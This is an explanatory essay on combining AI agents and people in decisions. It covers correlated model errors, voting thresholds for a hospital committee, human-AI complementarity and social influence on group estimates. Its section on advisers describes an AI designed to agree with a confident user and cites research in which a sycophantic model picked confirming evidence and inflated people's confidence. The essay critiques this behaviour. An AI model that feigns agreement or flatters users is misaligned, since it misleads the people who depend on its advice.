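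Li and Hai found no reliable difference between pairs of models from the same family and pairs from different families once they controlled for accuracy and task. Fortuna and Bertalanič found none either. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* that models clustered by ability, with Claude Opus 4.5 answering more like Gemini 3.1 Pro than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. An organiser therefore learns more from testing the agents on the same cases than from knowing which families they come from.

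Manrique and colleagues also tested a majority vote. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions on Colombian law, each with four options. The majority was right on 84.3% of them, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. But the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so that option could easily get more votes than the right answer.

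Manrique and colleagues conclude that no unsupervised rule for combining the models' answers could recover their collective knowledge. Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because they tested only an equal vote, and the panel included models with accuracy as low as 58%. A panel of the four strongest models might have done better. The researchers also identified the best model from its answers to the same questions used to test the vote, which an organiser choosing in advance would not have.

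Douven's forecasts suggest that weighting can improve on a plain average. He scored each forecast by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. On the 94 questions whose outcomes no model could have seen, the plain average of the 15 models scored 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. A simple weighted combination, with weights learned from 160 earlier questions, scored 0.241. The weights were almost unrelated to the models' individual accuracy, but were larger for models whose errors differed more from the others'. Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so a higher probability from those models lowered the combined forecast.

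No committee would give a doctor a negative vote, so an organiser can use this result only to choose whom to include. The gain was also small, since 0.241 is barely better than always forecasting 50%. The models answered from memory, without searching the web. Even so, market prices on the latest date covered by any model's training data were about twice as accurate as the models' average on the original 208 questions. The traders could react to one another and to the news, and some probably knew the subject well.

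AI agents also give similar answers to questions with no right answer, though how similar is in dispute. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models open-ended questions from real users, such as requests for slogans and ideas, and scored how close the answers were in meaning. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that two answers to the same question will always resemble each other. They collected pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of these still scored above the threshold that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of sameness. The original answers passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. Neither team collected answers from people, so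 it is unclear whether people would have varied more. For a committee that votes on protocols, the evidence on shared mistakes is more useful.

Some of the overlap may depend on how an organiser uses the models. Li and Hai initially asked the models for a one-word verdict. When they let eleven of the open models reason first, the correlation on bad items fell in all four tasks, by between 0.13 and 0.36, though the drop in mathematics could be due to chance. They found no clear change for the eight commercial models in the two tasks where they could measure it.

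### What people add

Two studies measured how much a group gains by including people as well as AI agents. In the study by Zöller and colleagues, physicians and five language models diagnosed written cases separately. The researchers then formed groups of up to five physicians with one or all of the models, using 1,928 cases that at least five physicians had diagnosed. Each physician or model listed up to five diagnoses. A diagnosis earned one point for first place on a list, half a point for second, a third for third and so on, and the method weighted these points by the source's accuracy on other cases. Each model had its own weight, but all the physicians shared one because many had diagnosed only a few cases.

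Individual physicians left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 49% of cases, and the models left it off in 34% to 54%, depending on the model. Groups of five physicians missed it in only 22%. When a model missed the diagnosis, a group of five had listed it 55% to 65% of the time, but a model had listed it in only 17% to 32% of the cases that the group missed.

Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians improved the group more than adding another physician did. Even the weakest model, which was less accurate than the average physician, usually helped a little. The models agreed with one another more than with physicians, especially when the models were wrong.

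The cases came from an online platform whose editors choose them partly for their teaching value, so they may include few of the simple cases that fill a normal clinic. Zöller and colleagues think the gains are probably an upper bound on what a hospital would see. The hospital committee has another reason for caution. There are tens of thousands of possible diagnoses, so members who are wrong tend to give different answers, while those who are right agree. When a committee can only accept or reject, any two members who are wrong have cast the same vote. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Society's summary of the study, notes that the advantage holds particularly for open-ended questions rather than simple yes-or-no ones.

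In *Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025), people and 18 language models did a task closer to a yes-or-no verdict, rating how likely it was that news headlines were genuine. Half were real, and the other half were real headlines altered by swapping two groups of people, such as men and women. Individual accuracy was only slightly better than chance, averaging 55% for people and 61% for models.

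Abels and Lenaerts measured the overlap between raters' errors with a statistic that is 1 when two raters get exactly the same headlines wrong and 0 when their errors are unrelated. It averaged 0.39 between people, 0.86 between models and 0.55 in mixed groups. They formed groups of 2 to 16 raters and combined the ratings with either a plain average or learned weights that could differ between headlines about age, ethnicity and gender. The table gives the accuracy of groups of eight. The "strong" models are those with the best scores on a general knowledge test.

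| Group of eight | Plain average | Weights learned for each kind of headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models picked at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and models picked at random | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Strong models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and strong models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Under a plain average, replacing some randomly picked models with people made the group slightly worse, because the people were less accurate and their judgments counted equally. Mixing helped when the models were strong, and it helped much more when the weights favoured people on the headlines they judged well. Groups of people gained the most from the weights, nearly 14 points, because different people were good at different headlines. The models gained less because there was less variety among them.

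The weights came from ratings of other headlines whose answers the researchers knew. A hospital will seldom have as many settled cases for each doctor and each kind of protocol, and weights estimated from a handful of cases would mostly reflect luck. The committee can get part of the benefit of weighting with equal votes, by choosing agents that are accurate and often right where the doctors are wrong. A doctor who does no better than chance on a certain kind of protocol should probably not vote on that kind.

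### How many approvals to require

Majority voting is one case of what Li and Hai, following earlier work on organisations, call a *k*-of-*n* rule. The group accepts a proposal if at least *k* of its *n* members approve. If *k* equals *n*, the vote must be unanimous, which lets few bad proposals through but also blocks many good ones. If *k* is 1, a single approval is enough, which suits collecting ideas that someone will check later.

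The best *k* depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the group could make it. Li and Hai combine these into one number, *κ* (kappa):

*κ* = (share of bad proposals × cost of a wrong acceptance) / (share of good proposals × cost of a wrong rejection)

The committee has already decided that a wrong acceptance is three times as bad as a wrong rejection. If half the protocols that reach the committee are better than the present treatment, *κ* is 3. If 60% are better, *κ* is (0.4 × 3) / (0.6 × 1) = 2. The rule's expected loss is the share of good protocols it rejects, plus *κ* times the share of bad ones it accepts.

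The more harm false approvals do, the more approvals the committee should require. Raising the requirement from four approvals to five changes the decision only when exactly four members approve. Those proposals are then rejected instead of accepted, which is worthwhile if accepting them would do more harm than good overall. If seven unrelated members are each right 80% of the time, exactly four approve 11.5% of good proposals and 2.9% of bad ones, a ratio of 4. The committee should therefore require a fifth approval only if *κ* is above 4.

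A split vote is weaker evidence when members tend to make the same mistakes. With the same seven members and a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, exactly four approve 10.4% of good proposals and 5.9% of bad ones, a ratio of 1.8. At a correlation of 0.6, the ratio is 1.3. A committee whose members share mistakes should therefore move away from a simple majority at a lower cost ratio than a committee of independent members.

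Li and Hai tested how much this matters on their 28 models. They estimated each agent's approval rates and the correlations from half of the items, used them to choose a threshold, and measured the loss on the other half. The committees had three to nine agents, and *κ* ranged from a quarter to 4. Multiplied by 100, the loss was 60.25 under majority voting. It fell to 52.50 when they chose the threshold from the costs and the approval rates, as if errors were unrelated, and to 50.77 when they also took the correlations into account.

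About 82% of the gain therefore came from the costs and the members' approval rates, which are much easier to estimate than correlations. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but improved the result only modestly. For committees of one model voting repeatedly, the whole procedure reduced the loss by just 2%, because the number of votes required makes no difference when all the votes agree. The reduction was about 20% for committees of different models.

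These results are for agents judging benchmark items with short answers and a clear right answer. Li and Hai also had to adjust three quarters of the estimated sets of correlations before their method could use them, and could not estimate a correlation for agents that approved or rejected nearly everything. The order of importance is probably more reliable than the exact gains.

### A panel and a threshold for the hospital

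The hospital has four doctors and three seats for AI agents. It could first ask perhaps ten agents to judge the past protocols, with the outcomes hidden. It would drop any agents whose accuracy is close to chance and look at the protocols that at least two of the doctors got wrong, since the committee needs help with those. It would then try each trio of agents with the four doctors and count the panel's mistakes, as in the example of B and C. Ten agents can form 120 trios, so with only 100 protocols, part of the best trio's score will be due to luck. The hospital should therefore choose the trio using half of the protocols and check it on the other half, as Li and Hai did.

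If two of the chosen agents run on the same model, the hospital should replace one of them or have them share a vote.

The committee can use the model to choose how many approvals to require. It has estimated that a wrong acceptance causes 24 avoidable complications and a wrong rejection causes 8. Suppose that half the protocols are better than the present treatment, and that each member approves 80% of the better ones and 20% of the worse ones. The table gives the expected number of avoidable complications per protocol.

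| Approvals required | Unrelated errors | *ρ* = 0.3 | *ρ* = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 of 7 | 0.53 | 1.67 | 2.47 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.65 | 1.38 | 2.11 |
| 6 of 7 | 1.70 | 1.71 | 2.02 |
| 7 of 7 | 3.16 | 2.61 | 2.31 |

One member deciding alone would cause 3.2 complications per protocol, and rejecting every protocol would cause 4. The best rule is four approvals if errors are unrelated, five at a correlation of 0.3 and six at 0.6. The hospital will not know its correlation precisely, and the real panel will be uneven, with agents that probably resemble one another more than they resemble the doctors. Five approvals is a sensible choice because in every column it causes at most about 0.12 more complications per protocol than the best rule. At a correlation of 0.3, it remains the best rule if between about 34% and 63% of the protocols are better than the present treatment.

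A five-approval rule also prevents either side from adopting a protocol alone. The four doctors need at least one agent to agree, and the three agents need at least two doctors. But any three members can block a protocol, so if the agents share a blind spot, they could reject good protocols that all four doctors support. The hospital can watch for this by recording how often the agents vote together against the doctors.

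The calculation assumes that members vote for whatever they think more likely. But the committee's written goal leads each member to vote yes only when the protocol has more than a 75% chance of being better. If members vote this way and the committee also requires five approvals, it counts the harm of a wrong acceptance twice. Suppose that cautious voting lowers each member's approval rate to 70% for good protocols and 10% for bad ones, with unrelated errors. Requiring three approvals would then be best, causing 0.42 avoidable complications per protocol, compared with 1.41 if five were required. It is simpler to ask members to vote yes when they think a protocol is probably better, and to account for the harm of wrong decisions when setting the number of approvals required.

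Li and Hai show that if members err together more on bad proposals than on good ones, a unanimous vote can be weaker evidence than a nearly unanimous one. In their example, nine members each approve 75% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and nine approvals are weaker evidence of a good proposal than eight. All seven members of the committee could approve a protocol that rests on one persuasive but flawed trial, because they have all read that trial. When a vote is unanimous, the chair could check whether the members relied on separate evidence before she counts it as seven opinions.

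## Designing an AI adviser that people trust and that can contradict them

A committee has to count an AI agent's vote even if nobody likes its reasons, but an AI adviser's knowledge affects a decision only if the person deciding listens. Between meetings, for example, the chair of the hospital committee alone decides whether each patient who doesn't quite fit an accepted protocol may follow it, after an AI adviser has recommended yes or no.

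Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The shortfall was in tasks where people chose from fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, the combination did better on average than the better of the two alone (0.19), though that could be chance.

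When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, whose AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, the chair will gain most from an adviser on the kinds of patients she already judges well.

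The pattern has held with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had AI agents find and code the newer experiments, which gave 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53), but in the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination again did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, although comparisons across studies cannot show that dividing the work caused the difference.

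Part of the shortfall may come from how researchers run the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session and never told them the right answers. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback. When the AI explained its advice and people learned the outcomes, the combination tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone (effect size 0.3, though the range of plausible values includes zero). With explanations but no feedback, it did clearly worse than the better of the two (−0.31). No study varied the feedback, so the evidence is only suggestive. It fits the guess about hotel reviews and birds, since people who never learn the outcomes cannot find out when their adviser is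 reliable.

### The cost of contradicting a confident person

Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, offer another reason why people fail to use good advice. They draw on earlier experiments in which people's trust in an AI depended heavily on how often it contradicted them when they felt sure. In their model, a person who is confident keeps their own answer whatever the AI recommends. When unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to the share of their confident judgements that it agreed with. If the adviser contradicts 30% of the chair's confident judgements, she follows it 70% of the time when she is unsure.

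The team's error follows from this. Let *a* be the share of all cases that the person gets wrong while confident. Among the cases where the person is unsure, let *h* be the share of all cases that the person would get wrong alone, and *m* the share that the AI gets wrong. Let *D* be the share of confident judgements that the AI contradicts. Then

team error = *a* + (1 − *D*) × *m* + *D* × *h* = *a* + *m* + (*h* − *m*) × *D*

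The team's error is the sum of the person's mistakes when confident, the AI's mistakes when the person is unsure, and a penalty for contradiction. The penalty is the AI's advantage over the person on the unsure cases, multiplied by how often the AI contradicts the person's confident judgements.

Suppose the chair alone would be wrong on 40% of the patients she is unsure about, and that she ignores an adviser on these patients as often as it contradicts her confident judgements. One adviser is wrong on 10% of the unsure cases and contradicts 30% of her confident judgements, so the team's error on the unsure cases is 10% + (40% − 10%) × 0.3 = 19%. Another adviser is wrong on 15% of the unsure cases but contradicts only 5% of her confident judgements, so the team's error is 15% + (40% − 15%) × 0.05, or about 16%. The chair does better with the less accurate adviser because she listens to it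 more often. If the more accurate adviser kept contradicting her as often, it would have to cut its own error from 10% to about 6% to give the same team error.

The penalty also grows as the adviser improves, because the chair loses more each time she ignores it. This limits what a hospital can gain just by buying a more accurate adviser.

An adviser can contradict a confident person often because it is wrong or because the person is. For yes-or-no decisions, and assuming that the two make unrelated errors, Amin and colleagues show that the contradiction rate is

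*D* = *α* × *e* + (1 − *α*) × (1 − *e*)

where *α* is the person's accuracy when confident and *e* is the AI's error on the same cases. If the chair is right on 90% of her confident cases, an adviser that is wrong on 25% of them contradicts her 30% of the time. If she is right on only 70%, an adviser that never makes a mistake also contradicts her 30% of the time. In the model, she trusts both advisers equally little.

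### Switching between an agreeing model and a complementary one

To keep team error low, an AI adviser should match people's judgements where they are confident and be right where they are unsure. Amin and colleagues argue that one model cannot do both well, and they illustrate this with simulated college admissions. Test scores better predict success for privileged applicants, whom the simulated evaluators judge confidently, while school grades are the better predictor for other applicants. A simple model that gives each measure a fixed weight has to compromise. Amin and colleagues prove that, when the two aims conflict, each further gain in agreement reduces accuracy on the unsure cases by more than the last, and this loss grows without limit as the model nears its maximum agreement. The trade-off is also steeper when people are less accurate on the cases they feel sure about.

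Amin and colleagues use two models. The agreeing model learns to predict what people would answer, mainly on cases where people are confident. The complementary model learns the right answers, mainly on cases where people are unsure. For each new case, the system shows the advice of the more confident model, so it never has to measure the person's confidence. Amin and colleagues prove that this rule does nearly as well as perfect switching under certain conditions. The agreeing model must be the more confident one wherever the person is confident. Elsewhere, it may be more confident only when its answer is almost as likely to be right as the complementary model's.

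If the switching worked perfectly for the chair, she would see an adviser that contradicted 5% of her confident judgements and was wrong on 10% of the cases she was unsure about. The team's error rate on those cases would be 11.5%, compared with 16% and 19% for the single advisers.

Amin and colleagues tested the approach on images of five everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

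| Adviser | AI alone | Person with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (person alone) | | 65.1 |
| Standard model, trained for its own accuracy | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Agreeing model only | 61.7 | 60.7 |
| Complementary model only | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| One model trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Switching between the two | 82.6 | 75.1 |

The paper reports relative gains of up to 9% over the standard model and 6% over the single model trained for the team, or 6.0 and 4.2 percentage points.

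These tests simulated the people who took the advice. The admissions test also used simulated data. For the images, the researchers used labels that people had given 500 pictures in a pilot study to simulate how a person would answer each of 4,054 test images. The simulated people then followed or ignored the AI according to the model's rule. The tests therefore show what would happen if people trusted advisers the way the model assumes, but not whether they do.

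Some of the advantage over a single model may also come from the design of the comparison. In the admissions simulation, the single model received only test scores and grades, while the switching system also received each applicant's group. In the image experiment, the researchers stopped training early, at about 65% accuracy, so that people could still contribute. A fully trained network can treat dogs and parachutes differently on its own. Amin and colleagues' proof concerns simple models, and a single large model might learn to agree with people in some cases and correct them in others.

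The last row of the table matches the finding of Vaccaro and colleagues. The switching system was right on 82.6% of images on its own, but on only 75.1% when a simulated person made the final decision. It was the best adviser in the test, and if only accuracy mattered, the simulated people should have let it decide.

### When agreement confirms mistakes

When the chair is confident and wrong, an adviser that has learned to predict her answers will predict the mistake and appear to confirm it. This does no harm in the model, which assumes that a confident person never changes their answer, so the adviser may as well agree and save its influence for cases where the person is unsure. The argument for an agreeing adviser depends heavily on this assumption.

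Suppose the chair sees equal numbers of cases where she is confident and cases where she is unsure, and that alone she is wrong on 30% of the first and 40% of the second. An adviser that never errs contradicts 30% of her confident judgements, so she ignores it on 30% of the unsure cases and gets 12% of all unsure cases wrong. If the same adviser pretended to agree whenever she was confident, she would always follow it on the unsure cases and get all of them right. But if she accepted four in ten of the honest adviser's objections, her confident mistakes would fall from 30% to 18%, which would offset her mistakes on the unsure cases. The two advisers would then do equally well, and the honest one would do better if she accepted more. It is therefore worth measuring how often people give way when they are truly confident before a hospital installs an adviser designed to agree.

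Agreement can also raise a person's confidence without giving them any new information. Suppose the chair is 80% sure that a patient can safely follow the protocol, and an adviser she believes is right 85% of the time agrees. She should become about 96% sure if the adviser judged the patient independently, but stay at 80% if it only predicted her answer.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that even a perfectly rational person falls into this trap if they don't know that the AI picks its evidence to fit their view. They tested this with 557 people who had to discover a rule behind sets of three numbers, starting from 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increasing by two" might see 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule. Of the people who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5%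 discovered it, compared with 8.4% when the researchers told the AI, GPT-5.1, to give examples that fitted each person's guess, and 5.9% when it had no such instruction. The uninstructed AI also raised people's confidence about as much as an AI told to agree.

If the chair grew more confident, she would also start ignoring advice on cases she used to be unsure about, and the system would respond by agreeing with her more often. Amin and colleagues' model leaves this out because it treats a person's confidence as fixed by the case. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) criticises work on complementarity more broadly for considering only single steps of an interaction. It points out that advice people like at the time can make them rely on an AI too much later, while an adviser that admits uncertainty or asks a question may be less popular but lead to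 better work over time.

Amin and colleagues accept that an agreeing adviser can reinforce poor decisions. In the table, people were 60.7% accurate with the agreeing model alone, compared with 65.1% without help. The closest they come to answering this problem is to say that the system should show the agreeing model only where people are confident, and that the gains from switching between models grow with people's accuracy on those cases. This answers the problem for people whose confidence is well founded, but not for those who are often confident and wrong. They do not address whether the system misleads its users.

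The chair's added trust in the adviser when it agrees with her does seem to rely on a misunderstanding, because she takes its agreement as a sign of good judgement. If the hospital told her that the adviser was only predicting her own answer on such cases, she would have no reason to trust it more. An honest version of the system could stay silent when she is likely to be confident and right, though these studies did not test whether silence preserves trust as well as agreement does.

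### Other ways to earn trust

The evidence on how much agreement increases trust is less settled than the model implies. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated an AI that sided with them as more capable and more moral, though the effects were fairly small. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites studies in which more agreement did not always increase trust, because the effect depended on the task and on how the AI expressed its agreement.

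Trust can also differ from reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a general impression of a system and reliance as what a person does with its advice in each case. Amin and colleagues use the words interchangeably. The chair could like her adviser because it agrees with her and still overrule it on the patients she needs its help with, or she could distrust it and follow it because she is tired. The hospital would learn more by looking at the cases in which she changed her answer than by asking whether she trusts the system.

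People may accept an adviser that disagrees with their decision if it shares their values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, the 121 participants chose the adviser that shared their values but not their decision 40% of the time, 8 percentage points more than the one that shared both. They were less drawn to it when they imagined giving the advisers a task, and the share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% for consulting one to 38% for letting one act on their behalf.

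The dilemmas in that study had no correct answers, so the study shows what people prefer but not whether they make better decisions. It still suggests how to word an objection. The chair's adviser could start from her definition of a complication and her concern for frail patients, then explain why this patient should not go home early.

### Advice from several AIs

The hospital could give the chair several advisers and let her see where they differ, instead of one that sometimes agrees and sometimes objects. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested panels of one, three and five AI advisers with 348 online workers in Asia. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person with a given 1994 profile earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater would want to meet their partner again.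 They answered each case, saw the advice and then gave a final answer.

The advisers were small decision trees, which classify a case through a series of questions. GPT-4o put each tree's reasons into words. Every tree was right on exactly 70% of the cases, while participants on their own were right on about 64%.

Three advisers helped more than one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, average accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. In the dating task, median accuracy rose from 64% with one to 68% with three. The number of advisers made no clear difference in the reoffending task, and five advisers were not significantly better than one in any task.

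People responded strongly to whether the panel agreed. The table covers the panels of three, and "the panel's answer" means the majority's answer when the panel split.

| Task | Switched to the panel's answer: all agree | Switched: one dissents | Kept a right answer when the panel was wrong: all agree | Kept it: one dissents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 84% | 44% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 56% | 28% | 42% | 75% |
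| Dating | 63% | 35% | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting adviser made participants about twice as likely to keep a right answer, and nearly three times as likely in the income task. It also made them less likely to adopt a right answer from the majority. Participants still became more accurate in all three tasks after seeing a split panel of three. After seeing a unanimous panel, they improved in the reoffending and dating tasks but not in the income task, where they had already done well.

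With five advisers, participants improved when four agreed and one dissented, but not when the panel split three to two. Tsuchiya and Baba think near-even splits confused people, and participants' confidence fell after them in the income and reoffending tasks. Such splits also tend to occur on hard cases, where there may have been little accuracy to gain.

Tsuchiya and Baba describe the influence of a unanimous panel as conformity pressure, but much of it could come from good reasoning. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time, and a person who is right 64% of the time should usually adopt it. A dissent makes the majority less intimidating, but it also makes its answer less reliable. Some participants reported social pressure, and one wrote, "I felt I had to go along", but average ratings of pressure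 were at most 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Of 18 correlations between following the panel and either feeling pressure or finding the AI intelligent, three were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. Giving three advisers names, faces and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor how much people followed them.

The trees were chosen for their varied predictions, unlike most sets of language models. Li and Hai's measurements of shared errors suggest that three commercial models would agree more often when they are wrong, so the chair would see fewer useful objections and more unanimous bad advice. The hospital should show her any objection, even if only one adviser raises it.

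### Whether shared AI errors reach the people who ask

If AI advisers make the same mistakes and people follow them, whole populations could come to share those mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for this among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and excluding questions that the models had probably seen answered in training made almost no difference.

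Part of that correlation comes from how errors are measured. Spiro subtracts the outcome, 1 or 0, from each forecast, so when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction. Two people who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors. Still, combining the three models helps little. By the standard formula, averaging three forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, and Spiro's estimate is 1.3.

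To see whether people had picked up the models' errors, Spiro took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the crowd's last forecast before November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' forecasts (a correlation of 0.20), but the crowd's later forecasts and the models' forecasts both tended to be closer to the truth than the crowd's earlier ones. After he allowed for movement towards the truth, the crowd had moved only about 2% of the distance to the models' forecasts, which could easily be chance (p = 0.36).

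This is weak evidence that no transfer took place. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the data are compatible with the crowd having moved up to 7% of the distance. Also, the forecasters had had ChatGPT for only about two months, and the three models whose forecasts Spiro used did not exist yet.

Spiro also compared the kinds of questions on which people and models went wrong. Before ChatGPT's launch, people already overestimated and underestimated the same topics as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 25 percentage points. After the launch, the correlation was −0.28, but only 60 questions fell in that period, so the change could be due to chance. Spiro concludes that the models probably learned these errors from human writing. An adviser with such errors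 would repeat people's own mistakes to them with the added authority of a second opinion.

How far an AI's mistakes spread may depend on who consults it and how their answers are used. Metaculus forecasters are practised, and their combined forecasts had about half the average squared error of the best model's (0.084 against 0.161), so they had good reason to overrule an AI. The site also combines their forecasts with a median, which changes little if a minority copy a model. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were less accurate than their advisers, and each decided alone. When a panel of three advisers unanimously gave a wrong answer, participants who had been right switched to it more often than not. The chair is an expert, but she also decides alone, so if she adopts the adviser's mistake about a patient, no one else's judgment will offset it.

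## Deciding when members see one another's views

When the full committee decides, the other members can offset the chair's mistakes if they form their own views before hearing hers. To keep those views independent, members can record their judgements privately, and the chair can reveal them in an order she fixed beforehand. On questions that stay open for months, she can also limit who sees whose results. Each of these measures takes time and can make members feel that colleagues are hiding something.

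### Recording first judgements privately

A first judgement is the answer a member records before seeing anyone else's. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) tested what happens to these answers once people can compare them. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve, seated in separate cubicles, and asked six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times. Between rounds, depending on the question, the students saw nothing, the average of the group's answers, or all twelve answers. They were paid only for accuracy, so they gained no money by agreeing.

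In Lorenz and colleagues' experiment, students' answers converged when they could see one another's, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the range of answers. To measure this, Lorenz and colleagues counted the answers on each side of the truth and took the smaller number, which is six when the truth lies in the middle of twelve answers. Seeing others' answers lowered this number by about one and made students more confident.

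By the diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of estimates shrinks while the group's error stays the same, the members must have become more accurate on average, so some of their extra confidence was justified. Lorenz and colleagues measured errors on a logarithmic scale because many students misjudged the order of magnitude. The harm is to whoever reads the answers afterwards. A hospital director who receives seven estimates between 10% and 12% cannot tell whether seven members judged the protocol separately or six of them moved towards the seventh.

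Members' first judgements may vary less just because they expect others to see them. This seems to have happened with the students, and Lorenz and colleagues suggest that they felt uneasy about standing out. The committee could therefore show the first figures without names.

Before the meeting, each member would enter a complication rate, the probability that the protocol is better than the current treatment, and the evidence for both. This protects information that only one member has. The agents need only seconds, but the meeting can't start until every doctor has read the file. If the entries are anonymous, nobody can ask the author of an odd figure what they saw. The chair could keep the names in a record that she opens only after everyone has revised their figures, and explain the rule in advance so that nobody takes it as a sign of distrust.

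### When seeing other estimates helps

Influence can also make the group more accurate. *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to decentralised networks, centralised networks or a control group. In decentralised networks, everyone was connected to the same number of others and saw their estimates. In centralised networks, some members had far more connections than the rest. The control group revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's. The average estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks, even as members' estimates converged. In the centralised networks it was as likely to get worse as to get better, because it moved towards the central members' estimates.

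The decentralised groups improved because people whose estimates were closer to the truth tended to revise them less, which gave them more influence. In the committee's earlier example, one doctor estimates 6%, an AI agent 12% and a second doctor 15%. Their mean is 11%, and the true rate is 10%. Suppose that after all three see the figures, the agent, who is closest to the truth, stays at 12%, the first doctor moves halfway to the mean and the second doctor moves all the way. The estimates are now 8.5%, 12% and 11%, and their mean is 10.5%, half as far from the truth as before. If instead the second doctor stays at 15%, the agent moves halfway and the first doctor moves all the way, the new mean is 12.5%.

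Pilgrim and Becker give a formula for how far the mean moves:

change in the group's mean = *s* × *c* × *r*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the first estimates, *r* is the correlation between members' influence and their estimates, and *c* is the standard deviation of members' influence divided by its average. When the agent keeps its first estimate, the members at 6%, 12% and 15% have a third, a half and a sixth of the influence on the final mean. This makes *s* 3.7, *c* 0.41 and *r* −0.33, so the mean falls by half a percentage point. If all three had equal influence, *c* would be zero and the mean could not move. Equal visibility therefore helps only by letting influence become slightly unequal in a way that moves the mean closer to the truth. An AI agent can upset this if it keeps its estimate because it is consistent and not because it has good evidence, since it then gains the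 influence of an expert.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Everyone in Lorenz's groups also had equal access to the others' answers, and the group's error fell slightly, though the statistical tests only partly supported this. Madirolas and de Polavieja later reanalysed Lorenz's data and found that students closer to the truth revised less, as in Becker's networks. Much of what Lorenz and colleagues report as harm is the loss of spread among the answers, while Becker and colleagues look at the accuracy of the average.

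How the first estimates are distributed also matters. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people. Groups did better with equal influence when a bell curve fitted their first estimates best, but did better with some members having more influence than others when the estimates had a long tail of very high values, as most sets did.

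Suppose the seven members estimate 6%, 8%, 9%, 10%, 12%, 15% and 80%, and the truth is 10%. Their mean is 20%, so the estimate of a member picked at random would be closer to the truth six times out of seven. This is a poor reason to let one member dominate, because the committee can keep influence equal and use the median, which is 10%. The median was also closer than the mean in Lorenz's experiment, where the students' mean estimate of Swiss murders was 838, their median was 170 and the true number was 198.

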